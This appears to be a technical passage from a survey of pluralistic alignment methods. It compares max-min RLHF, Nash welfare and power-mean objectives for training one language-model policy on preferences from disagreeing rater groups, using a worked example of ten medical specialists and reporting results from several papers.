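*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) shows that max-min is equivalent to a weighted average with the least favourable weights. In the specialists' case, C has the highest weighted score when the majority's weight is between 3/8 and 2/3. The majority's actual weight of 0.8 is above that range, so expected reward picks A. Without C, the least favourable weights are 9/17 for the majority and 8/17 for the minority, and A and B tie.

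The KL penalty also matters less than it does for expected reward. If the starting model sends A and B equally often, the best policy without C splits 47 to 53 at all three strengths in the earlier table (β = 10, 1 and 0.1). Any other split would lower one group's average by more than it could reduce the penalty.

### How MaxMin-RLHF trains a policy

Chakraborty and colleagues' method requires a record of which rater made each comparison, but not of which group the rater belongs to. It infers the groups and then trains the policy:

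1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign every rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices taken together.
3. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of the raters assigned to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. Estimate the policy's average score under each reward model and find the lowest.
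5. Take a PPO step on that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty, and go back to step 4.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when some of the labels are missing. They can separate the groups even if the reward models initially differ only slightly. Suppose one model gives treatment X a 60 percent chance of winning a comparison and the other gives it 40 percent. If a specialist chooses X five times out of five, those choices have a probability of 0.6⁵ = 0.078 under the first model and 0.4⁵ = 0.010 under the second, so the specialist joins the first group. Refitting then widens the gap between the models. The method needs several comparisons from each rater.

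Steps 4 and 5 can reach a compromise that is neither group's first choice. A PPO step favours B when it uses only the minority's reward and A when it uses only the majority's. When the steps alternate, their combined effect depends on the sum of the two groups' scores, which is 11 for A, 12 for B and 14 for C, so C gains on both A and B. Without C, the policy moves back and forth around the 47/53 split as the two groups take turns being worst off.

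### What one reward model costs a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the harm that a single reward model does to a group with distinctive preferences. They assume that rewards are linear in a response's features and that data are unlimited.

1. Fitting one model to pooled comparisons pulls its predictions towards the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback.
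2. The distance between this average and a group's own preferences is at least (1 − s) · ε. Here s is the group's share, and ε measures how much further its preferences lie from those of some reference group than any other group's do.
3. Predictions can differ by that much only if the underlying rewards differ too, which sets a minimum error in the reward.
4. The group's own objective, its average reward minus the KL penalty, then falls short of the best it could have had. The minimum shortfall grows with the error in the reward and shrinks as the penalty gets stronger.

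With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. If the majority always picks A over B and the minority always picks B, that distance is 1. The pooled model predicts that A wins with probability 0.8, which is 0.8 from the minority's preference and 0.2 from the majority's.

*MaxMin-RLHF* calls this an impossibility result. The result measures a shared policy's shortfall against a policy trained for one group alone, which no shared policy can match for groups that want different things. Always sending C, for example, gives each group 7, while a policy of its own would give it 10. The result therefore doesn't favour max-min over other ways of sharing a policy. The argument for max-min is that dividing the loss evenly is fair.

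### Tests with simulated raters

The first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80 percent preferred positive reviews and 20 percent preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 played the raters, following written descriptions of what each group liked. Chakraborty and colleagues first varied the ratio of majority to minority raters and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

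| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

A ratio of two to one was enough to push accuracy for the minority below chance. A developer could easily miss this, because if the test raters had the same 10:1 ratio as the training raters, overall accuracy would be 0.689, slightly better than the 0.686 with equal groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses controlled data and fixed clusters of raters, and likewise traces the harm to how the reward model is built.

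Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's on 50 test prompts. The table gives the win rate for the majority, then for the minority, on three pairs of simulated groups.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
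| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Max-min helped the minority in all three cases without visibly hurting the majority. One policy could satisfy both groups, so they apparently resembled the specialists when reply C is available. If each prompt counts once, a win rate near 50 percent on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, so the consistency across pairs is better evidence than any single gap.

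However, the comparison with the 10:1 model overstates max-min's advantage. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the raters behind the max-min reward models as evenly split between the two groups, so those models had far more minority data to learn from. The single reward model trained on equal numbers from each group is the fairer baseline, and it closes between 46 and 80 percent of the minority's gap without max-min.

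### When the worst-off group is also small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minority shares from 1 to 20 percent to test what happens when the minority supplies little data. Under max-min, the two groups' results came close to parity only when the minority share reached about 20 percent. Max-min gives a small group full weight, but that group's reward model learns from few comparisons. The model's error shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, and PPO then optimises the errors along with the preferences.

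Their remedy is to let the groups share most of a reward model. One layer, trained on every group's comparisons, extracts a few features of a response, and each group has its own weights for combining them. Raters who disagree about treatments may still agree about clarity or arithmetic, so the majority's data can help measure what the minority values. Each group's weights must still be learned from its own comparisons, so this should work best for groups that weigh similar criteria differently.

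Mukherjee and colleagues tested the remedy on film reviews and on school mathematics problems, where the majority mostly wanted short answers and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions. They built these preferences from formulas and automatic scorers. The table shows the minority's average score.

| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared layer |
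|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A max-min policy trained on the true scores reached 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics, so both methods leave a lot of room for improvement. The shared layer clearly helps very small groups. On mathematics it did worse once the minority supplied 15 percent of the data, perhaps because a few shared features could no longer represent all that the separate model had learned. Max-min's score on mathematics also fell from 0.24 to 0.14 as the minority's share rose from 1 to 5 percent. More data should not lower the score, so the training runs probably vary by more than the reported errors of about 0.003.

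Developers could also collect more feedback from the minority. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats the choice of whose feedback to collect as a budgeting problem and bases it on the feedback's estimated effect on welfare across people.

### Max-min without PPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO by minimising the largest of the groups' DPO losses. Their method is also abbreviated to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the PPO variant of that name. Each group has a weight, which the algorithm multiplies by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's latest loss. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the policy on the weighted loss. Groups whose losses stay high therefore have more and more influence on training.

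Ramesh and colleagues' policy receives the group's name in the prompt, which makes the problem much easier. If the prompt names the school of medicine, the policy can give A to one school and B to the other. The groups then compete for training effort, not over the answer, and perfect training would produce the best policy for each group with or without the max-min step. Ramesh and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs.

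The training effort still matters in practice. In simulations with two groups of equal size but different difficulty, weighting groups by size had no effect, while the adaptive weights lowered the worse group's loss. Ramesh and colleagues also used a variant of DPO to train Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The weights shifted towards the two countries on which the model was initially least accurate, and the worst-off country's accuracy rose. But the training data used each country's most popular answer as the winner, so minorities within a country had no influence.

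Wang and colleagues avoid most of the training by combining finished policies. They train one policy π_g for each objective and prove that the max-min policy, after an adjustment of the rewards described below, is proportional to

π_1^λ₁ · π_2^λ₂ · … · π_K^λ_K

The exponents λ are the least favourable weights mentioned earlier, and they add up to 1. Multiplying probabilities favours responses to which no group's policy gives a near-zero probability. At β = 1 and with equal starting probabilities, a policy trained for either group of specialists sends C to 5 percent of patients, because each group prefers another response to C. The combined policy sends C to 63 percent of patients.

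One test compared policies on three objectives (helpful, harmless and humorous), with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. At β = 0.5, the lowest of the three win rates was 53.1 percent for the combined policy, 47.6 percent for a policy trained only to be helpful, and 46.1 percent for MaxMin-RLHF. Max-min training with PPO therefore did worse on its own criterion than a policy that ignored two of the three objectives, which suggests that the optimisation is hard to get right.

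### Comparing one group's scores with another's

Finding the worst-off group requires comparing rewards between groups, which pairwise comparisons do not support. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards leaves every Bradley–Terry prediction unchanged, but it can change the best policy. If the minority's reward model is 3 points lower on every reply, the best policy changes from sending every patient C to sending 62.5 percent of patients C and the rest B. If it is 8 points lower, every patient gets B. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely on their assumption of linear rewards to make comparisons between groups meaningful.

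Developers can choose a common zero point, but their choice affects the result. Wang and colleagues list several conventions, such as subtracting the lowest reward that a group gives to any response. For the specialists without reply C, this convention raises A's share from 8/17 to 9/17, so more than half the patients now get the majority's treatment. Wang and colleagues instead subtract the reward, net of the KL penalty, that each group could have obtained from a policy trained for it alone. Max-min then minimises the largest shortfall from a group's own best policy. This standard is sensible, but it still relies on a one-point shortfall meaning the same to every group. Nash welfare, the subject of the next section, removes the dependence on each group's unit of measurement.

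Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, also compare each group's result with the best that group could have had, but they aim to do well for every group at once. They point out that limiting the largest loss can still leave groups with smaller losses far from their own best. Their algorithm handles a single prompt, learns from one comparison per user, and gives different groups different mixes of responses. The groups may overlap but must be named in advance. For each group, the algorithm guarantees the distortion limit that Gölz and colleagues proved to be the best possible for a whole population.

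In a study based on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off of six groups averaged 1.08, where 1 means the group did as well as with its best single mix and higher values are worse. Nash learning from human feedback, which serves everyone the same mix, averaged 1.28. Choosing coffees at random averaged 1.12, so the worst-off group did better with no training than with training on the whole population.

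This approach depends on knowing which group a user belongs to. It suits coffee drinkers, who rate what they drink. But a patient doesn't belong to either school of specialists, so there would be no basis for choosing whose advice to give.

### Careless and hostile raters

Max-min maximizes the reward of the least satisfied group, so a rater who scores every reply low can have great influence over training. Suppose an eleventh rater forms a separate group and scores B at 1 and the other two replies at 0. That rater's average can't exceed 1 and nobody else's can fall below 1, so the best policy always sends B. If the eleventh rater instead scores everything at 0, no policy can raise the minimum, and only the KL penalty still influences training.

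The raters need not be malicious. Chakraborty and colleagues list poor quality control and differences in expertise among the sources of diverse preferences, and their clustering method cannot distinguish a careless group from a principled one.

Larger groups are the simplest protection, since one person's scores count for little in the group's average. But experts are scarce, and in a group of two, one careless specialist is half the group. Measuring shortfalls also helps. If the policy always sends C, the eleventh rater loses only one point while both groups of specialists lose three, so C wins again. But a rater can still change the result by exaggerating. If the eleventh rater scores B at 10 and both A and C at 0, the best policy sends B to 56 percent of patients and A to 44 percent, and never sends the compromise, C.

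Another option is to give the worst-off group only part of the weight. Ramesh and colleagues concede that max-min may be "overly conservative" and offer a parameter that balances worst-case performance against the average. Suppose the objective puts weight t on the worst-off group's average and 1 − t on the overall mean. Without reply C or the eleventh rater, the best policy always sends A when t is below 0.34 and uses the 47/53 split when t is above it. The policy switches abruptly at that threshold unless the KL penalty smooths the change.

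At t = 0.5, this blend protects the two dissenters and stops the eleventh rater from dictating the answer. But if that rater is on the panel with the original scores of 1 and 0, their average is always the lowest, so the dissenters are no longer the worst-off group and the policy sends A to everyone. A hostile rater can therefore harm a genuine minority even when the policy doesn't choose the answer that rater wants.

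Brodkey and colleagues also mention an approach from Latham and Moharrami that maximises overall welfare while guaranteeing protected groups a minimum level. With a floor of 5 for the two dissenters and all three replies available, the best policy sends A to a third of patients and C to the rest, for a mean of 7.4. Developers have to choose the floor and decide which groups deserve one, so an unvetted rater can't claim protection simply by giving low scores.

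### Who defines the groups

Max-min protects only the groups that developers or a clustering algorithm has identified. Suppose the ten specialists work in two hospitals, each with four who favour X and one who favours Y. If developers group them by hospital, both groups have the same average for every policy, and max-min sends A to every patient, as expected reward does. Demographic labels can fail in the same way when raters disagree within groups rather than between them.

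Dividing raters into smaller groups protects more of them, but it leaves less data for each reward model and gives a careless rater more chances to distort the result. Clustering raters by their choices needs no group labels, and in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments it placed all the simulated raters correctly after four rounds. Those raters came from two groups with clearly different instructions, and the algorithm was set to find two. Real experts may be harder to cluster, since the same expert may agree with one school on dosage and another on surgery.

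In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) use neither group labels nor a fixed number of groups. They start with many random reward models or policies and put the raters' comparisons in random order. At each comparison, they discard the candidates that disagree with the rater, unless all of them do, and continue until one candidate is left or the comparisons run out. Different orders favour different sets of compatible judgments, so repeating the process with small random changes builds up a varied collection of candidates. They prove that if raters make no errors, this kind of search should keep the best policy for each hidden group. The result is a set of candidate viewpoints, and developers who want a single policy still have to decide which of them count as groups.

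### Averaging over prompts

MaxMin-RLHF compares groups' average scores over all prompts, so a group's high scores on one subject can hide its low scores on another. Suppose half the prompts are the treatment question without reply C, and the other half are about the wording of appointment letters, where the only available style scores 1 with the majority and 10 with the minority. If the policy always answers the treatment question with A, both groups average 5.5 overall. Sending B to any patient would lower the majority's average. The max-min policy therefore never recommends treatment Y, because the minority's high scores on the letters make up for its low scores on treatment.

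Taking the minimum separately for each prompt would restore the 47/53 split on the treatment question, but it would also rule out trades between prompts that benefit both groups. Suppose that on one prompt the majority scores two replies at 6 and 5, and the minority scores them at 1 and 10. On a second prompt, the roles are reversed. Prompt-by-prompt max-min sends each reply half the time, and both groups average 5.5. If each group instead gives way on the prompt it cares less about, both average 7.5.

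Developers could average each group's reward over the prompts in a subject area, then take the minimum across groups within that area. Gains for the specialists on one treatment question could then offset losses on another, but their satisfaction with the appointment letters could not make up for being ignored on treatment.

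## Nash welfare

Max-min puts all the weight on the worst-off group, while expected reward lets a large group's gains outweigh any loss to a small one. Nash welfare lies between the two. It multiplies the groups' average scores together, so a policy does badly if any group's average is close to zero, but every group still counts. Give each group g a weight w_g, with weights that add up to 1, and write U_g(π) for the group's average score over prompts and over the policy's responses. Training then maximises

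Σ w_g · log U_g(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The sum of logarithms ranks policies in the same order as the product of the averages, each raised to the power of its weight. The averaging comes before the logarithm, so this is a policy-level objective. The name Nash welfare comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, whereas Nash learning from human feedback, covered in the next section, uses his idea of the equilibrium of a game.

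Halpern and colleagues give a case where two responses have the same mean, 2, but different Nash welfare. One is worth 2 to everyone, and the other is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Multiplying the two halves' values gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the first response and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second, so the first has higher Nash welfare. Developers can't make this distinction if each rater has made only one comparison, for the reasons given in the section on preference data.

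### The ten specialists

Weight the majority at 0.8 and the minority at 0.2, and suppose the policy sends reply A to a share a of patients and the compromise C to the rest. The majority's average is 7 + 3a and the minority's is 7 − 6a. At the best a, a small increase in A's share gains as much from the majority's logarithm as it loses from the minority's:

0.8 · 3 / (7 + 3a) = 0.2 · 6 / (7 − 6a)

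This gives a = 7/15, or 47 percent. Adding some of B would not help. The table shows the best policies, leaving aside the KL penalty.

| Replies | Weights | Best policy | Majority's average | Minority's average | Mean over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 and 0.2 | 47% A, 53% C | 8.40 | 4.20 | 7.56 |
| A, B | 0.8 and 0.2 | 84% A, 16% B | 8.71 | 2.45 | 7.46 |
| A, B, C | 0.5 and 0.5 | Always C | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
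| A, B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 43% A, 57% B | 5.44 | 6.13 | 5.58 |

With the first set of weights and all three replies, the minority's average rises from 1 under expected reward to 4.2, and the mean over all ten specialists falls by only 0.64. But almost half the patients still receive A, even though a reply that everyone accepts is available.

Because Nash welfare weights groups by size, a very small minority can also lose completely. With all three replies available, the best policy always sends A once the majority exceeds 20/21 of the panel, about 95 percent. Max-min, which ignores group sizes, would still send C.

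### Reusing PPO

The derivative of log U is the derivative of U divided by U. The slope of the welfare term is therefore

Σ (w_g / U_g) · ∇U_g

The policy gradient for a group's average score is ∇U_g = E[ r_g(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]. Substituting this into the sum gives

E[ ( Σ (w_g / U_g) · r_g(x, y) ) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

This is the ordinary policy gradient for a single combined reward, the sum in the inner brackets. Each group's reward counts in proportion to the group's weight divided by its current average score. Developers can therefore keep their PPO code and change only the reward:

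1. Sample a batch of responses and score each one with every group's reward model.
2. Update a running estimate of each group's average score.
3. Add up the groups' rewards, multiplying each by w_g / U_g.
4. Take a PPO step on the combined reward, with the usual KL penalty, and start again.

Suppose the policy begins by sending A, B and C equally often. The averages are 6.33 for the majority and 6 for the minority, and the combined rewards are 1.30 for A, 0.59 for B and 1.12 for C. PPO raises A's share the most. If A's share reaches 90 percent and C has the rest, the minority's average falls to 1.6, so its reward counts for much more. The combined rewards are then 0.95 for A and 1.45 for C, so PPO moves back towards C.

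At the 47/53 optimum, A and C both have a combined reward of exactly 1. If developers froze the weights there, every mixture of A and C would score the same. No fixed reward can therefore train the policy to this split, so the weights have to keep changing in response to the policy.

They also have to be accurate. The average of 1/U over noisy estimates is higher than 1 divided by the true average, so small batches exaggerate the influence of a group whose scores are low or erratic. Estimating the averages from earlier batches also avoids a problem with GRPO. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the whole group of sampled responses, and calculates where training would settle for six of them. GRPO did no better than the simpler REINFORCE algorithm in any of 18 settings, and often did far worse.

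### From the mean to the minimum

Expected reward, Nash welfare and max-min belong to one family, the power means:

( Σ w_g · U_g^p )^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the weighted mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the weighted product, and as p falls towards −∞ it becomes the lowest average. In the gradient, group g's reward counts in proportion to w_g · U_g^(p−1). The further p falls, the more a group's low average matters and the less its size does, which is why group sizes drop out of max-min altogether. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the specialists' best policies are:

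| p | All three replies | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | Always A | Always A |
| 0.5 | 78% A, 22% C | Always A |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 47% A, 53% C | 84% A, 16% B |
| −1 | 25% A, 75% C | 68% A, 32% B |
| −∞ (max-min) | Always C | 47% A, 53% B |

The shares change gradually here, whereas the blend of max-min and mean in the previous section jumped from one policy to another. Gradual change is not guaranteed in general. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that a small change in p can produce a very different policy. They suggest giving decision-makers a short list of policies instead of asking them to choose p. Their algorithm finds a set in which, for every p up to 1, at least one policy achieves a chosen fraction α of the best possible welfare. The size of the set grows at most in proportion to log κ / log(1/α), where κ is the ratio of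 the highest possible reward to the lowest. In a simulated health programme deciding which beneficiaries to contact, three policies were enough for α = 0.6, and each favoured different age and education groups.

### When each group values only its own answer

Nash welfare gives each view a share of responses equal to its weight if no group sees any value in the others' answers. Suppose group g scores its own answer at v_g, which is above zero, and every other answer at 0. If the policy sends that answer with probability p_g, the group's average is v_g · p_g. Leaving out the KL penalty, the objective is

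Σ w_g · log(v_g · p_g) = Σ w_g · log v_g + Σ w_g · log w_g − KL(w ‖ p)

The first two terms on the right don't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when the shares p equal the weights w, and positive otherwise, so the best shares are the weights.

The Nash split does not depend on the scores v_g. If the eight specialists scored A at 10, the other two scored B at 5, and each group gave every other answer zero, the split would still be 80 to 20. Expected reward would send only the answer with the highest w_g · v_g. Max-min would equalise v_g · p_g, so the group that scored its own answer lowest would get the largest share. In the original case without C, Nash welfare gives A 84 percent rather than 80 because each group gives the other's reply a little value.

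A KL penalty pulls the answers' shares towards those of the starting model. If that model gives the two answers equally often, A's share is 66 percent at β = 1 and 78 percent at β = 0.1. Weakening the penalty brings the policy closer to the raters' split, whereas under expected reward, weakening it pushes the minority answer's share towards zero.

### Multiplying the scores of each response

Developers could instead multiply the groups' scores for each response and maximise the expected product. With the same weights as exponents, A gets 10^0.8 × 1^0.2 = 6.3, B gets 2.8 and C gets 7.0. This objective scores each response separately, so without a KL penalty the optimal policy always gives C, or always A if C is unavailable. When each group values only its own answer, every product is zero, so all policies score the same.

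Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, defend taking the product of users' rewards before averaging. In their example, one policy gives two users rewards of (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. Another always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. The Nash welfare of the average rewards is higher under the first policy, although it leaves one user with nothing every time. Taking the product before averaging ranks the second policy higher.

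Kim and colleagues suggest taking the product before averaging if a single run matters most, and averaging first if the policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate. A medical chatbot fits both descriptions, because it answers thousands of questions but a patient may ask only one.

The choice also affects how hard the best policy is to find. For one reply to one prompt, either version is manageable. For a sequence of decisions, Fan and colleagues prove that maximising the expected Nash welfare of the total rewards is APX-hard, which means that unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the optimum. Their proof treats sharing out indivisible goods as a sequence of decisions, in which items arrive one at a time and the agent chooses who gets each one. A near-optimal policy would then give a near-optimal allocation, which earlier work had shown to be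 hard to find.

If the objective averages each person's reward before combining the results across people, giving someone an item with probability 0.3 works like giving them 30% of it. This makes the problem concave, and efficient algorithms exist when there are few enough states and actions to list. The problem is not concave in a language model's parameters, but the same is true of expected-reward training.

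The hard version could still matter for long conversations. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys desserts for a household whose members have different tastes. To treat them fairly, it has to remember whose favourite it bought last week, so the best choice depends on history as well as the current request.

### The case from axioms

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, start from four conditions on how to rank policies:

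- A policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher.
- Swapping people's identities changes nothing.
- If one policy ranks between two others, some blend of those two ranks level with it.
- The ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each person's average scores under them.

They prove that if at least four actions are always available, any measure that meets all four conditions ranks policies by the product of people's averages. Max-min fails the first and last conditions. The sum fails only the last, the ratio condition, so the choice between the sum and the product depends on whether that condition is accepted. It implies, for example, that doubling one person's average from 1 to 2 exactly makes up for halving another's from 10 to 5. The ratio condition is reasonable only if zero has a definite meaning.

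The second condition also affects the weights, but the theorem doesn't determine whether the specialists or the groups should count as the people. If the people are the ten specialists, the product contains the majority's average eight times and the minority's twice, which is the same as weighting the groups at 0.8 and 0.2. If the people are the two groups, their weights must be equal.

Mandal and Gan also show that with n people, the Nash policy gives each person at least 1/n of what they would get under max-min. For a dissenting specialist, that is a tenth of 7, or 0.7, which is lower than any score they give a reply. The guarantee therefore offers them no real protection, although their actual average of 4.2 is much higher.

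*The Sign Estimator* (2025) bases its objective on a rival theorem, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both rank lotteries by expected utility, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities.

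Nash welfare violates the requirement that society rank lotteries by expected utility, under which a lottery can never be better than all of its possible outcomes. The weighted product is 6.3 for always sending A, 7.0 for always sending C and 7.3 for the 47/53 mixture. The two theorems therefore have different implications for whether dividing the chances between groups is valuable in itself.

### Guarantees when rewards come from comparisons

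The axioms take each group's scores as given. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* analyzes how much Nash welfare a policy loses when developers have to estimate the scores from a limited set of comparisons. It assumes that each of M parties makes n comparisons and that developers know which party made each one. Each party's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, but the parties' weights differ along only r directions, where r is much smaller than d.

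The method estimates all the parties' weights together and, as described earlier, assumes the worst case within a margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a multiple of

C* · √( ( r² + d · r² · log(d) / M + log(M/δ) ) / n )

C* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the features that matter for the best policy. The term containing d shrinks as M grows, because every party's comparisons help identify the shared directions. The same bound holds for the sum and for max-min, with C* defined for the best policy under each, so choosing Nash welfare doesn't worsen the guarantee.

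The paper tested the method on a simulated problem with 24 parties, three prompts and nine possible responses. Pooling all the comparisons into one reward model left a large gap in Nash welfare at every sample size. Fitting each party separately did better as the data grew, but never as well as joint estimation.

These guarantees cover only policies that always give the same response to a given prompt, so they don't apply to the specialists' 47/53 mixture. If only A and B are available and the two groups are equal parties, the products are 10 for A and 20 for B, so every patient gets B. The analysis also gives the parties equal weight and assumes they answer honestly.

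### Experiments on language models

Researchers have run few language-model experiments with this objective. The closest ones from 2025 and 2026 either take the logarithm or product before averaging, use a different formula, or involve no disagreement between human raters.

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, added a term inspired by Nash welfare to the training of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They wanted it to answer factual questions equally well for users from 75 simulated social groups, while adapting its style to each. Removing the Nash term lowered accuracy, especially for the group that the model served worst:

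| Test | Mean accuracy, without and with the Nash term | Worst group's accuracy, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet (social bias) | 0.708 → 0.788 | 0.613 → 0.773 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.786 → 0.805 | 0.713 → 0.800 |

These are averages over only two runs, but the gains for the worst-off groups are large. Every group should receive the same correct answer, so one group can gain without another losing. The experiment shows that a logarithm can even out quality, but it doesn't test whether a logarithm can protect a minority view.

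*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on the geometric mean of two scores for each response, one for the user's benefit and one for the model's. The model's score combined answer quality, brevity and the soundness of its reasoning about the exchange. On four sets of tasks, this joint measure rose by 7.2 percent and answer quality by 4.9 percent compared with the baselines. *C-MORAL* (2026) also uses a geometric mean as the GRPO reward, for a model that designs molecules, to favor molecules with every required property at once. Both papers multiply scores for a single response, and neither involves rater groups.

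Two projects use other formulas from the welfare literature to combine rewards from different groups of people. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that its adaptive rule scores about 0.99 on a fairness index, where 1 means all groups give the same response the same reward. But the model scored between 0.83 and 0.98 before any preference training, so the groups' rewards were already similar. *APPA* (2026) is closer to the PPO loop above. When rewards become too unequal, it gives more weight to groups with low past rewards, but unlike max-min it never reduces any group's weight to zero.

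Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested Nash-MTL, which applies Nash bargaining to the direction of each training update. The competing objectives were accuracy, brevity and clarity. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell while the other two improved, as it did with most of the methods they compared. But on Qwen3-1.7B, all three improved.

Lu and Jiang also prove that a small training step raises an objective's average if its reward is positively correlated with the combined reward across responses, and lowers it if the correlation is negative. When the policy sends A, B and C equally often, the minority's scores are negatively correlated with the combined Nash reward, so the first update lowers the minority's average. By the end of training, that average has fallen from 6 to 4.2. Nash welfare leaves the minority better off than expected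 reward does, but it can still leave them worse off than they were under the starting model.

### Where zero is

Multiplying all of one group's scores by ten adds a constant to that group's logarithmic term and leaves the best policy unchanged. So Nash welfare, unlike expected reward and max-min, doesn't depend on whether one group uses larger units than another. But adding a constant to the scores can change the best policy completely. The table uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a starting model that sends each available reply equally often.

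| Zero point | All three replies | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| The scale's own 0 | 47% A, 53% C | 84% A, 16% B |
| Each group's lowest score | 47% A, 53% C | 80% A, 20% B |
| Each group's average under the starting model | 9% A, 91% C | No policy is better for both groups |
| Ten points below the scale's 0 | Always A | Always A |

If zero is far below all the scores, gaining one point raises everyone's score by nearly the same percentage, so Nash welfare behaves like the mean. As with max-min, comparisons can't show where zero should be. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* adds a fixed constant to keep all rewards positive and acknowledges that a different constant may lead to a different policy.

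*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests based on game theory, measures each player's payoff relative to that player's lowest available payoff in the game. This method handles negative payoffs, and adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change the result. However, an option can affect the result even if the best policy never uses it. The majority gives its lowest score, 2, to B, which the best policy never sends when C is available. Removing B would raise the majority's zero point from 2 to 7 and A's share from 47 to 80 percent.

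Measuring from the starting model ensures that no group ends up worse off, but it treats the starting model's behavior as a fair baseline. In the case without C, this method offers no way to choose, because any change helps one group and hurts the other.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) instead requires that adding the same number to everyone's rewards not change the ranking. This condition replaces the power means with formulas based on the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, the form used for entropic risk, and excludes the Nash product. It solves only part of the problem, because adding a number to only one group's rewards can still change the best policy.

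Zero and negative averages cause a more immediate problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and negative numbers have no real logarithm. An eleventh rater who scores every reply at 0 makes the product zero for every policy, so training has nothing to maximise. The previous section's other example was a rater who scores B at 1 and the other replies at 0. If all eleven raters have equal weight, the best policy then sends B to 27 percent of patients, compared with all of them under max-min. If the scale started at 1, so that this rater scored B at 2 and the others at 1, B's share would be zero.

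Nguyen and colleagues add a small constant ε inside the logarithm, which prevents an infinite penalty at zero. The size of ε determines how large that penalty is. With ε = 0.001, falling from 1 to 0 lowers the logarithm three times as much as falling from 10 to 1. With ε = 1, it lowers the logarithm less than half as much.

### Choosing the weights

When all three replies are available and the majority's weight w is between 2/3 and 20/21, the best share for A is 3.5w − 7/3. That share is zero at a weight of 2/3, 47 percent at 0.8 and 82 percent at 0.9, so the choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of formula. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that weighting groups by population and weighting them equally reflect different moral priorities, and that in high-stakes uses the choice may need public or institutional justification as well as good predictive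 performance.

Weighting groups by size makes the policy depend on how many supporters of each treatment the hospital happened to recruit. If it had recruited five of each, the policy would always send C, even though the evidence for the treatments had not changed. Equal group weights avoid that problem but depend on how developers draw the groups. If they split the eight majority specialists into four pairs who still agree with each other, the majority holds four of five equal weights, and A's share rises from zero to 47 percent. The same split has no effect when groups are weighted by size.

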